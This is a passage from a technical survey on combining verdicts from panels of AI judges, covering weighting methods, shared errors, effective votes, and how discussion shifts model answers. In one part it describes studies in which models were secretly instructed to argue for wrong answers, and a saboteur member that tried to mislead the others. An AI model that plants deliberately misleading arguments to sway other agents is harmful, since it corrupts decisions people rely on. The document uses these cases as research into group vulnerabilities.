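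Adding up the points gives every answer a weight, but some reflectors are too generous or cannot spot mistakes. A reflector that gives 2 points to almost every answer, for example, provides little evidence about which ones are correct. WISE therefore extends Dawid-Skene to estimate error tables for the solvers' answers and the reflectors' scores together. It then corrects the scores and adds them up across rounds of discussion, giving later rounds more weight, so that the fourth counts four times as much as the first.

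The researchers tested the system on 840 problems from children's mathematics competitions, many with pictures. The first and last panels in the table used the same models as solvers and reflectors. In the middle panel, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Phi-4 scored the solutions.

| Solvers | Majority vote | Plain Dawid-Skene | Uncorrected scores | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemma 3 | 63.9% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
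| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 61.1% | 62.6% | 59.1% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 77.4% |

Uncorrected scores helped the first panel, hurt the second and made almost no difference to the third. WISE beat majority vote in all three, but its lead in the newest panel was only about 17 problems. In that panel, even a majority vote among the revised solutions did better than the best single model, GPT-5.2, which scored 72.0% alone. Most of the improvement therefore came before the weighting, from discussion or from having several attempts.

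### When a group agrees with itself

All of these methods can overestimate the accuracy of judges who make the same errors. In the panel of one 90% expert and three 70% laypeople, suppose the laypeople copy the same source on half of the claims. The source is also right 70% of the time, so each layperson's accuracy stays the same. But any two laypeople now agree on 79% of claims instead of 58%, while each still agrees with the expert on 66%.

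Putting these rates into the formula at the start of this section gives the expert an accuracy of 71% and each layperson 88%, almost the reverse of the truth. The agreement rates would not reveal the error to the designer, because an independent panel with those accuracies would produce the same pairwise agreement rates. The laypeople gain so much weight that any two of them can overrule the expert and the third layperson.

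| Rule | Laypeople independent | Laypeople share a source on half of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Weights estimated from agreement | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| Majority vote, ties at random | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Surprisingly popular, from agreement rates | 78.4% | 80.5% |

When panel members share errors, the estimated weights do worse than equal votes. The surprisingly popular rule then becomes the best of the voting methods because it discounts members who often agree, but it still falls well short of the expert.

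Dawid-Skene has the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the method assumes conditional independence, and that the version it tested uses agreement with the majority to decide which of its two groups of cases to label correct. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds that judges often share prompts, which is another reason they fail together.

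**Modelling the common causes.** CARE tries to separate the quality of an answer from other things that move the judges' scores together, such as its length or style. It starts from the *precision matrix* of the scores, which shows how closely two judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges. It then splits this matrix into two parts:

$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two models that copy each other's behaviour. $L$ represents hidden influences shared by many judges. CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, assumes that the strongest of these influences is quality and weights judges by how strongly they respond to it. CARE-Tensor, which suits yes-or-no verdicts, sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and looks for patterns across all three.

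Zhao and colleagues report that CARE-SVD had the smallest error on all six of their scoring datasets, up to 26.8% below that of majority vote. CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets with yes-or-no verdicts or preferences. On one of these, it reached 77.9%, compared with 70.1% for majority vote and 55.1% for Dawid-Skene. It also resisted some tricks that fool many judges at once. When the answer was only a semicolon, a majority of judges accepted it 44% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did.

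The weak point is the assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If length affects most judges' scores more than correctness does, CARE-SVD will mistake length for quality and give the most weight to the judges whose scores depend most on length. Shin and Sala, who also worked on CARE, prove that the scores alone cannot in general show which shared influence is quality, however much data there is. When quality and a shared bias affect the scores equally strongly, swapping the two would leave the scores unchanged. In their own tests, both versions of CARE did slightly worse than majority vote on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies and on another of political claims.

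Their alternative is to change something that should not affect an answer's score, such as its formatting or length, and give less weight to judges whose scores change. With 32 pairs of original and altered texts for each type of change, this was the most accurate method on 11 of 12 datasets. On one set of chatbot comparisons, it scored 64.6%, compared with 59.6% for the better version of CARE and 51.7% for majority vote. The pairs need no known answers, but the researchers used some known answers to choose the types of change and the settings. The method also cannot detect a false belief that all the judges share, because reformatting a text does not change that belief.

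A more direct check is to test the panel on a small set of claims with known answers. On 50 such claims, the expert in the example would get about 45 right and each layperson about 35, which would usually be enough to show that the weights estimated from agreement wrongly favoured the laypeople.

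## Letting the members discuss before they vote

When panel members discuss a case before voting, they can gain votes for their own answer by persuading others. Suppose an expert says "false" and three laypeople say "true". If the expert persuades two of them, an equally weighted vote gives "false" by three to one, the same verdict as a vote without discussion in which the expert outweighed the three laypeople combined. If the laypeople persuade the expert, the expert's first judgement gets no weight. Discussion therefore implicitly weights the members' first judgements, and the weights can differ from case to case.

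Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, describe this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a formula from sociology for how opinions spread in groups. In each round, member $i$ updates its probabilities to

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the member's initial judgement and $b_i(t)$ is its current one. $\gamma_i$ is the member's stubbornness, $\alpha_i$ is the pull of its current judgement, and $w_{ij}$ is the attention it gives to member $j$. If the process settles, every final judgement is a weighted average of the initial ones. Averaging the final judgements then gives a linear pool with weights that nobody chose.

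Suppose an expert gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and a layperson gives it 80%. In each round, the layperson averages its initial judgement with the expert's latest one. The expert puts a weight of 0.1 on its initial judgement and 0.9 on the layperson's latest one. The expert ends at 67% and the layperson at 74%, for an average of 70%. A linear pool of their initial judgements would give the same result with a weight of 0.86 on the layperson.

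### How teams dilute their experts

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of models that talk freely can match its best member. Four models answered alone, then shared their answers and talked for four rounds in random speaking order. Each then gave a final answer separately, and the majority answer became the team's answer.

In one set of tests, the "expert" was a model that was given expert information about the task. One task was to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and the expert saw the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The others were to similarly rank items for survivors of a yacht fire and to rank four candidates for student president. All members were Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average error, which is the total number of places the items are from their correct positions.

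| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Discussion did little or no harm when all four members had the expert information. With one expert among three laypeople, a team could fail because it did not identify the expert or because it did not follow the expert. Naming the expert solves only the first problem. On the two survival tasks, it barely reduced the error, so nearly all of the shortfall came from not following a known expert. In the student election, it removed almost half of the shortfall.

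The instructions told members to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for clear reasons. An automatic search for better instructions on the Moon task produced a prompt that told members to copy the expert exactly, which leaves nothing to discuss. The team's error was still 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert.

Pappu and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which they say reliably match an expert's performance once they know who the expert is. The experiments on equality bias described earlier suggest otherwise, since people kept giving a weaker partner nearly equal weight even when they knew about the difference. Those experiments used visual judgements, where neither partner could prove their answer to the other, so each finding may hold for its own kind of task.

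To see what went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label behaviour in about 30 conversations per task. In one conversation, the expert refused to rank a heating unit higher because the spacesuits already controlled temperature, and another member then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, the shortfall was larger in teams whose non-experts compromised more (a correlation of 0.55) or whose expert gave way more (0.58), and smaller in teams whose non-experts deferred more (−0.44). The correlations were stronger in the student election, at 0.69, 0.61 and −0.68 respectively, but none were significant in the yacht task. The teams contained different models, so the correlations may partly arise because the models that compromise most are also worse at ranking.

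Larger teams fell further behind the expert. Across teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. Every added member was a layperson, so a plain average of the rankings would also have moved further from the expert's ranking as teams grew. The same dilution may limit the harm a bad member can do. In teams without an expert, a saboteur given the worst possible ranking did little damage, although there were only three runs per setting.

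Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions).

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team not told | Team told | Best individual | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
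| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The losses of 6.3% to 41.1% come from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract says that teams lose up to 41.1% even when they do know. These losses are relative to an ideal that picks a correct member whenever there is one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28%, which is 41.1% below the ideal of 47.5% but only one point below GPT-5, the best member.

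Undirected teams scored within two points of the best individual on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below on MATH-500. With 100 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five points, so only the MATH-500 gap is large enough to take seriously. Two of the MATH-500 team's four members were right less than 40% of the time. The team reached 71% accuracy when members could stay silent if they had nothing to add.

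Teams that were told which model was strongest on each problem beat the best individual model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose that model using the correct answers, which aren't available outside a test, and the SimpleQA prompt stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

Discussion also beat a majority vote without discussion on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. The gain was largest on the benchmark where GPT-5 scored 29% on its own and the other three models each scored 15% or less. An equal vote lost GPT-5's advantage and discussion recovered it, but asking only GPT-5 would have done the same with much less computation. A weighted vote might have too, but the study did not include one.

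### Why talking may not raise accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting without discussion usually did at least as well as debate. Each panel consisted of five copies of one small model, which debated by reading one another's answers and revising their own. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of debate 73.8% and a vote on the initial answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate did better on some benchmarks, for instance by up to 2.7 points on common-sense questions with Qwen. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, while copies that read everyone's answers fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

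Their explanation treats each member's belief as a tally of points for every possible answer. A member with seven points for the correct answer and three for wrong ones answers correctly 70% of the time. In each round, it adds a point for every answer it reads. If five members have this tally and each reads all five answers, 3.5 of the answers are correct on average. The member's expected share of points for the correct answer is then

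$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.70$$

which is where it started. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*: it may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value stays the same. The average accuracy of the real models was also roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion can make the vote less accurate if it makes members agree without making them individually more accurate. If five members are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If discussion always leaves them unanimous and each is still right 70% of the time, the vote is also right 70% of the time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three model families, where debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more unanimous errors.

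The theorem requires the other members' average belief to match the member's own, so it does not apply directly to an expert among laypeople. Under the same tally rule, an expert at 90% and three laypeople at 70% would move towards the group's average of 75%. The laypeople would improve and the expert would get worse, which resembles what happened in the survival tasks.

A weakness of the argument is that members in the model count answers and ignore reasons. A proof that anyone can check therefore influences them no more than a bad guess does. Real discussions can do better if the members recognise a good argument, and the gains in mixed teams suggest that they sometimes do.

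Choi and colleagues tried to protect correct answers during debate. In one version, members kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. Giving the copies different professional roles helped on medical questions, where debate beat the vote by 84.2% to 82.4%, a lead of about five questions. On school mathematics, every form of debate with different roles scored below the vote.

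### Pressure from the group

A member may change its answer because of a good argument or because it is outnumbered. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model read five opinions and then decide. Zero to five of the opinions came from models secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models coped with one or two such opinions, but their accuracy fell sharply once there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%.

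Following a majority is sometimes reasonable. If five laypeople are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the odds in favour of their unanimous answer on a yes-or-no question are $(7/3)^5$, or about 69 to 1. An expert whose own answer has odds of 9 to 1 should then defer to them. But a model cannot distinguish five independent opinions from five repetitions of the same mistake.

Other influences are harder to defend. In the same study, a single wrong opinion did more damage when it was longer, even though the extra text made it no more accurate. More capable models were also more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. Discussion meant to favour experts may therefore favour whichever member writes the most fluent argument.

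Sometimes models hardly change their votes during discussion. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve copies of one model played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, and 17 of 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. GPT-4o jurors changed about one vote per trial. Most juries started with assigned votes, and all had strongly written characters, so the result may reflect the role prompts more than a general tendency of models to keep their votes.

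In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing another member's confidence. Some models became more confident in the claim whether it was true or false. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average belief of a pair rose by about 0.25 per exchange on false claims and 0.23 on true ones. With such models, repeated exchanges push the whole group towards believing a claim, even a false one, almost regardless of what its members believed at first.

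In simulations with 10,000 members, populations based on four of the eight models ended up believing false claims. Real groups of twelve had similar results. After eight rounds, Qwen2.5-7B groups gave false claims an average probability of 0.73, while Llama 3.1 8B groups gave them 0.14. Changing who talked to whom made little difference. The real groups discussed only two false claims, and members exchanged confidence levels without arguments, so the results are a reason for caution about particular models rather than about all discussion. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. The pairwise test takes little enough computation to run on any model that will take part in a discussion.

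These models also often moved to an opinion outside the range between their own and the one they heard, which a weighted average cannot produce. The Friedkin-Johnsen model is therefore only an approximation, and a poor one for some small language models.

### When influence follows competence

Bause and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in panels of GPT-5.4 Mini and two larger Qwen models. Each panel had five copies of one model, usually with different prompts, which discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The researchers fitted the formula above to each discussion to calculate how much weight each initial judgement had received. The weights varied from question to question, and a few members usually received most of the weight. Members more confident than the others gained the most influence. More accurate members also tended to gain influence, though the link was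 weaker.

They prove that a discussion beats the best single member if

$$\text{specialisation gain} + \text{diversity} > \text{routing regret}$$

The specialisation gain is the improvement from following the best member on each question instead of the best member overall. Diversity is the benefit of averaging different judgements, and routing regret is the loss from giving weight to members who are not the best on that question. All three are defined in terms of the Brier score, so the result is less useful for a panel that only has to give an answer.

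Suppose each of four members knows a different quarter of the questions. Each member assigns 90% probability to the correct answer on the questions they know, and 25% to each of the four options on the rest. By the paper's formula, following one member beats an equal average if the discussion picks the member who knows the answer more than 39% of the time. But the equal average assigns about 41% to the correct answer and about 20% to each wrong one, so its first choice is always right.

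Following the confident member gives a different answer from an equal average only if the others lean towards the same mistake. If the three uninformed members each assign 60% to the same wrong answer and 15% to the correct one, an equal average of all four members favours the wrong answer by 46% to 34%. A discussion that follows the confident expert gets this case right, but it would fail if the confident member were wrong.

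In the experiments, discussion often beat both an average of the initial judgements and a fixed set of weights, though panels with role or style prompts sometimes did slightly worse than the average. Each discussion had about 25 fitted numbers, so some of the variation in weights may be noise. The members' initial confidence and agreement predicted much of the variation, so it cannot all be noise.

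Discussion seems most useful when the members are different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion improved the collective answers of mixed groups without anyone naming an expert, but it did not help groups made up of copies of one model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. For teams of copies, three rounds of discussion did no better than a vote on nine independent answers from the same model with the same budget.

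### Voting or consensus

Some systems let members talk until they agree, while others take a vote after a fixed number of rounds. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared four voting rules and three levels of required agreement in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), using three copies of Llama 3 8B in expert roles. They report that voting was 13.2 points better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus was 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks.

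The first figure is not robust. It averages voting's leads over consensus of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on multi-step questions. On the mysteries, the small model failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. The 70-billion-parameter version followed them, and the large gap disappeared. The voting panels also talked for an average of 3.4 rounds and the consensus panels for 1.4, so the panels differed in length of discussion as well as in the final decision rule.

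On the multi-step questions, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when every member drafted an answer before seeing anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when members saw only one another's latest solutions, without a conversation. Extra rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that panels that had to reach consensus were significantly less accurate than those that voted after debating, whether or not the votes were weighted.

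### When to add a discussion

The designer should always collect and store independent votes before discussion begins. Members need an initial answer anyway, so this takes no extra work. The stored votes provide a fallback verdict and a way to check whether discussion improved the result.

Most cases don't need a discussion. In the earlier panel of one expert with 90% accuracy and three independent laypeople with 70% accuracy each, at least two laypeople agree with the expert in 73% of cases. The other 27% contain about three-quarters of the weighted vote's errors, so the designer can have the panel discuss only those. This saves computation, since four members who talk for four rounds need at least 24 model calls per case, compared with four for a vote.

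When members disagree on a case, a sensible default is to have them exchange answers and reasons once, then vote separately. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. The old log-odds weights are unsuitable for the final votes, because members who have read the same arguments no longer provide independent evidence. The designer can estimate new weights from cases with known answers.

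Discussion is most justified when members hold different facts. In one version of the student election, each model had private information about one candidate, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong ranking. No formula could recover the private facts from their initial votes. The teams' average error was 5.0 when they did not know who held which information and 3.8 when they did, compared with 2.6 for a single model with all the information. But if every member can read all the documents, it is simpler to give them to the best single judge.

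Before adopting discussion, the designer should test it on cases with known answers and count how many verdicts it corrects and how many it makes wrong. Suppose it changes 30 verdicts on yes-or-no questions, correcting 18 and making 12 wrong. The net gain of six has a standard error of about 5.5, so it could easily be luck, and the independent vote is still the better choice because it needs fewer model calls.

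## Measuring how many errors the members share

A panel cannot improve on its best member if all its members make the same mistakes, whether they vote immediately or talk first. A designer can measure how many errors the members share by having each one separately judge a set of cases with known answers.

For each member, write a column with a 1 for every case it got wrong and a 0 for every case it got right, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. If members $i$ and $j$ have error rates $q_i$ and $q_j$ and are both wrong on a share $q_{ij}$ of the cases, their *error correlation* is

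$$r_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij} - q_i q_j}{\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)\,q_j(1-q_j)}}$$

Suppose an expert gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and a layperson gets 300 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 30 claims. If they are both wrong on 60, the correlation between their errors is 0.22, which is the covariance (0.03) divided by the product of the standard deviations (0.137).

Members with different error rates cannot reach a correlation of 1. If the layperson repeated all 100 of the expert's errors, and so could never correct the expert, the correlation would be only 0.51. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) therefore divide each correlation by the highest value that the two error rates allow in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Dividing the example's actual correlation by 0.51 gives 0.43, which is a fairer measure for a panel that mixes experts and laypeople.

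### The effective number of votes

The average correlation over all pairs, $r$, gives the *effective number of votes* of a panel with $k$ members:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Ten members with an average correlation of 0.2 have 10/2.8, or about 3.6, effective votes. Ten more members would raise this only to 4.2, and adding more could never raise it above $1/r$, which is 5.

The formula comes from survey research, where ten interviews in one household reveal less about a city than ten interviews in different streets. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the same idea to estimates and found that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

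Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, derive the formula for a panel whose members all have the same error rate $q$ and whose pairs all have the same correlation $r$. The share of members who are wrong varies from case to case, with variance

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\,r\big]$$

With $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent members, the variance would be $q(1-q)/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

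Real panels rarely meet either assumption, so the result is a rough average, and it describes only how noisy the members' average error is. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose three members are each right 70% of the time and no two members' errors are correlated, which gives exactly three effective votes. The majority is right 78.4% of the time if the members are fully independent, 73% if they are never all wrong at once, and 91% if all three are wrong whenever any two are.

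Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every member fails at once. In tests of 67 models on 330 maths problems, every model failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. It is therefore worth counting these shared failures directly as well as calculating the correlations.

The effective number of votes is more directly useful in significance tests. Hossain and colleagues had ten small judges compare pairs of chatbot replies, in samples of 100 pairs. On one type of question, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. A test that uses a panel to compare two systems should therefore count each case once instead of counting every vote separately.

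### The worked panel with shared errors

In the panel of one 90% expert and three 70% laypeople, the log-odds weights let the laypeople overrule the expert only if all three disagree with it. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 91.0% of the time.

Now suppose the laypeople copy one another on a share $c$ of the cases. Each is still right 70% of the time, but on those cases they always vote together and outweigh the expert, so the panel is right only when they are. Its overall accuracy is

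$$(1-c) \times 0.91 + c \times 0.70 = 0.91 - 0.21\,c$$

If the laypeople always err together, the panel's accuracy is 70%. The panel's one-point gain over the expert disappears when $0.21\,c = 0.01$, or when copying occurs in only 4.8% of cases. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| Share of cases copied | Expert's errors corrected | Expert's right answers spoiled | Accuracy of the panel | Effective votes |
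|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 343 | 243 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 361 | 366 | 89.95% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 414 | 734 | 86.8% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 700 | 2,700 | 70.0% | 1.6 |

For example, with 5% copying, the laypeople are all wrong in 0.95 × 2.7% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.07% of cases. The expert is right in 90% of these, so the laypeople outvote a correct expert in 3.66% of all cases.

The effective number of votes barely reflects this. Any two laypeople's errors have correlation $c$, but the expert's errors are unrelated to theirs, so the average over all six pairs is only $c/2$. At 5% copying, the panel is no longer any better than the expert, but it still has 3.7 effective votes out of 4. At 100%, the panel contains two independent judges, but the formula gives 1.6 votes because the correlations are so unequal.

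A better check for this panel is to count how often the laypeople are right when they all disagree with the expert. If they are right less than half the time, the expert should decide alone. These cases are rare, however. A test with 1,000 known answers would contain only about 60 to 70, so the measured share of cases where the laypeople are right would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

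### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli measured shared errors in the nine-model panel described at the start. Its members were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which come from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Two of these, MNLI and SNLI, are the sets of sentence pairs mentioned earlier. In AlphaNLI, models choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot replies. For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the majority label of 100 human annotators counts as correct.

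| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
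| Prediction for independent members | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single model beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three datasets and was about as accurate on MNLI. The panel had few effective votes on all four datasets, even though its accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. On MNLI, the full panel had 2.18 effective votes and an average panel of five already had 1.96, so the additional members added little. Removing a member raised accuracy in six of nine cases, by up to 1.3 points.

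On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the models kept their accuracies but made errors independently, the expected error rate on unanimous answers would be about 0.02%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent, and they chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51.

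Weighting members by accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap between the MNLI panel and the prediction for independent members, and none of the gap elsewhere. This is weak evidence about panels with a real expert, because the nine models were nearly equal on MNLI, with accuracies between 64.4% and 71.8%. With weights that similar, the best four models cannot outvote the other five, so the weights can only break ties, and there were only 11. Even the log-odds weights for three possible answers would be too similar to overturn a five-four majority.

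Dawid-Skene closed about 11% of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than majority vote on MNLI. The correlation-based weights, which favour members whose errors overlap less with the others', produced the largest single gain, on RewardBench, and the largest loss, on AlphaNLI. A designer with spare cases could try these weights, but only with a separate test to check whether they help.

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the answers left the MNLI panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but the lower accuracy could also mean that this prompt suits the task badly.

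Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. But the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini's correlation with Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16. A designer should therefore measure the correlation for each pair rather than infer it from which companies made the models.

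The answer key is a weakness of the study because annotators often disagreed. At least 80% of them chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, no label had the support of even half the annotators, so the models may only have sided with a large minority. Ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clear items.

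Kohli also estimates that ten human judges would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets with human labels, which corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, which is like asking ten new people about every item. Kohli did not test a fixed panel of ten people, and the same pool of annotators supplied the correct answers. The human advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

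Kohli picked the best model using the test items themselves, which slightly inflates that model's score. With 1,000 items, this could easily explain the near-tie on MNLI but not the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

### Newer models share more errors

Many of Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones do not seem more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies from a newer version of RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The table compares this panel with larger ones on the same pairs.

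| Panel | Members | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The leading models shared few errors with the small ones (correlation 0.07). Their very different error rates are part of the reason, but would still have allowed a correlation of nearly 0.5. Adding the small models therefore more than doubled the number of effective votes, but the eleven-member panel was less accurate than the three-member one because the small models made too many errors.

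On 300 comparisons about safety, the order was reversed. The three leading models averaged 71% individually but only 68.0% as a panel, while the eleven-member panel reached 71.3%. With so few comparisons, these differences could be due to chance. A panel with few effective votes can also still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the 21 judges had only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed each judge alone.

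### When members choose the same wrong answer

On questions with several possible answers, two members can both be wrong but choose different answers, so their votes don't support each other. The error columns don't show whether wrong answers matched, so the answer each member gave is also worth recording. Kim and colleagues did this for 349 models, in addition to the 71 described earlier, on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Every pair agreed more often than random picks would.

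Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. In the 71-model data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

However, random picks are a weak baseline, because exam questions often include wrong options written to tempt people who half know the subject. Two people working separately would therefore also agree on more than 13% of their errors. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap is specific to language models.

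Whatever its cause, this kind of agreement leads votes to wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model judges others by using its own answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that this makes weaker models look better than they are, because the judge accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. The judge also marks some correct answers as wrong, so models that are more accurate than the judge look worse than they are.

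Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower in the different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method of reading the internal activity it was slightly higher. The share of cases on which two members are both wrong depends on their error rates as well as their correlation, and in this study each accounted for about half of it.

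*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels chosen for variety gave fewer wrong majority answers than other panels of similar ability on all ten benchmarks. The benefit was small. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the difference was about 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions.

### A different kind of judge with the same errors

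A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Decision models are classifiers that give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models applied marking criteria to essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already marked.

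Seven of the nine sets of texts mostly used graded scales. From each of these, the researchers took the 12 errors on which Jev was most confident, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on them, and 242, or 96.0%, repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have done so. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% if the errors had been independent.

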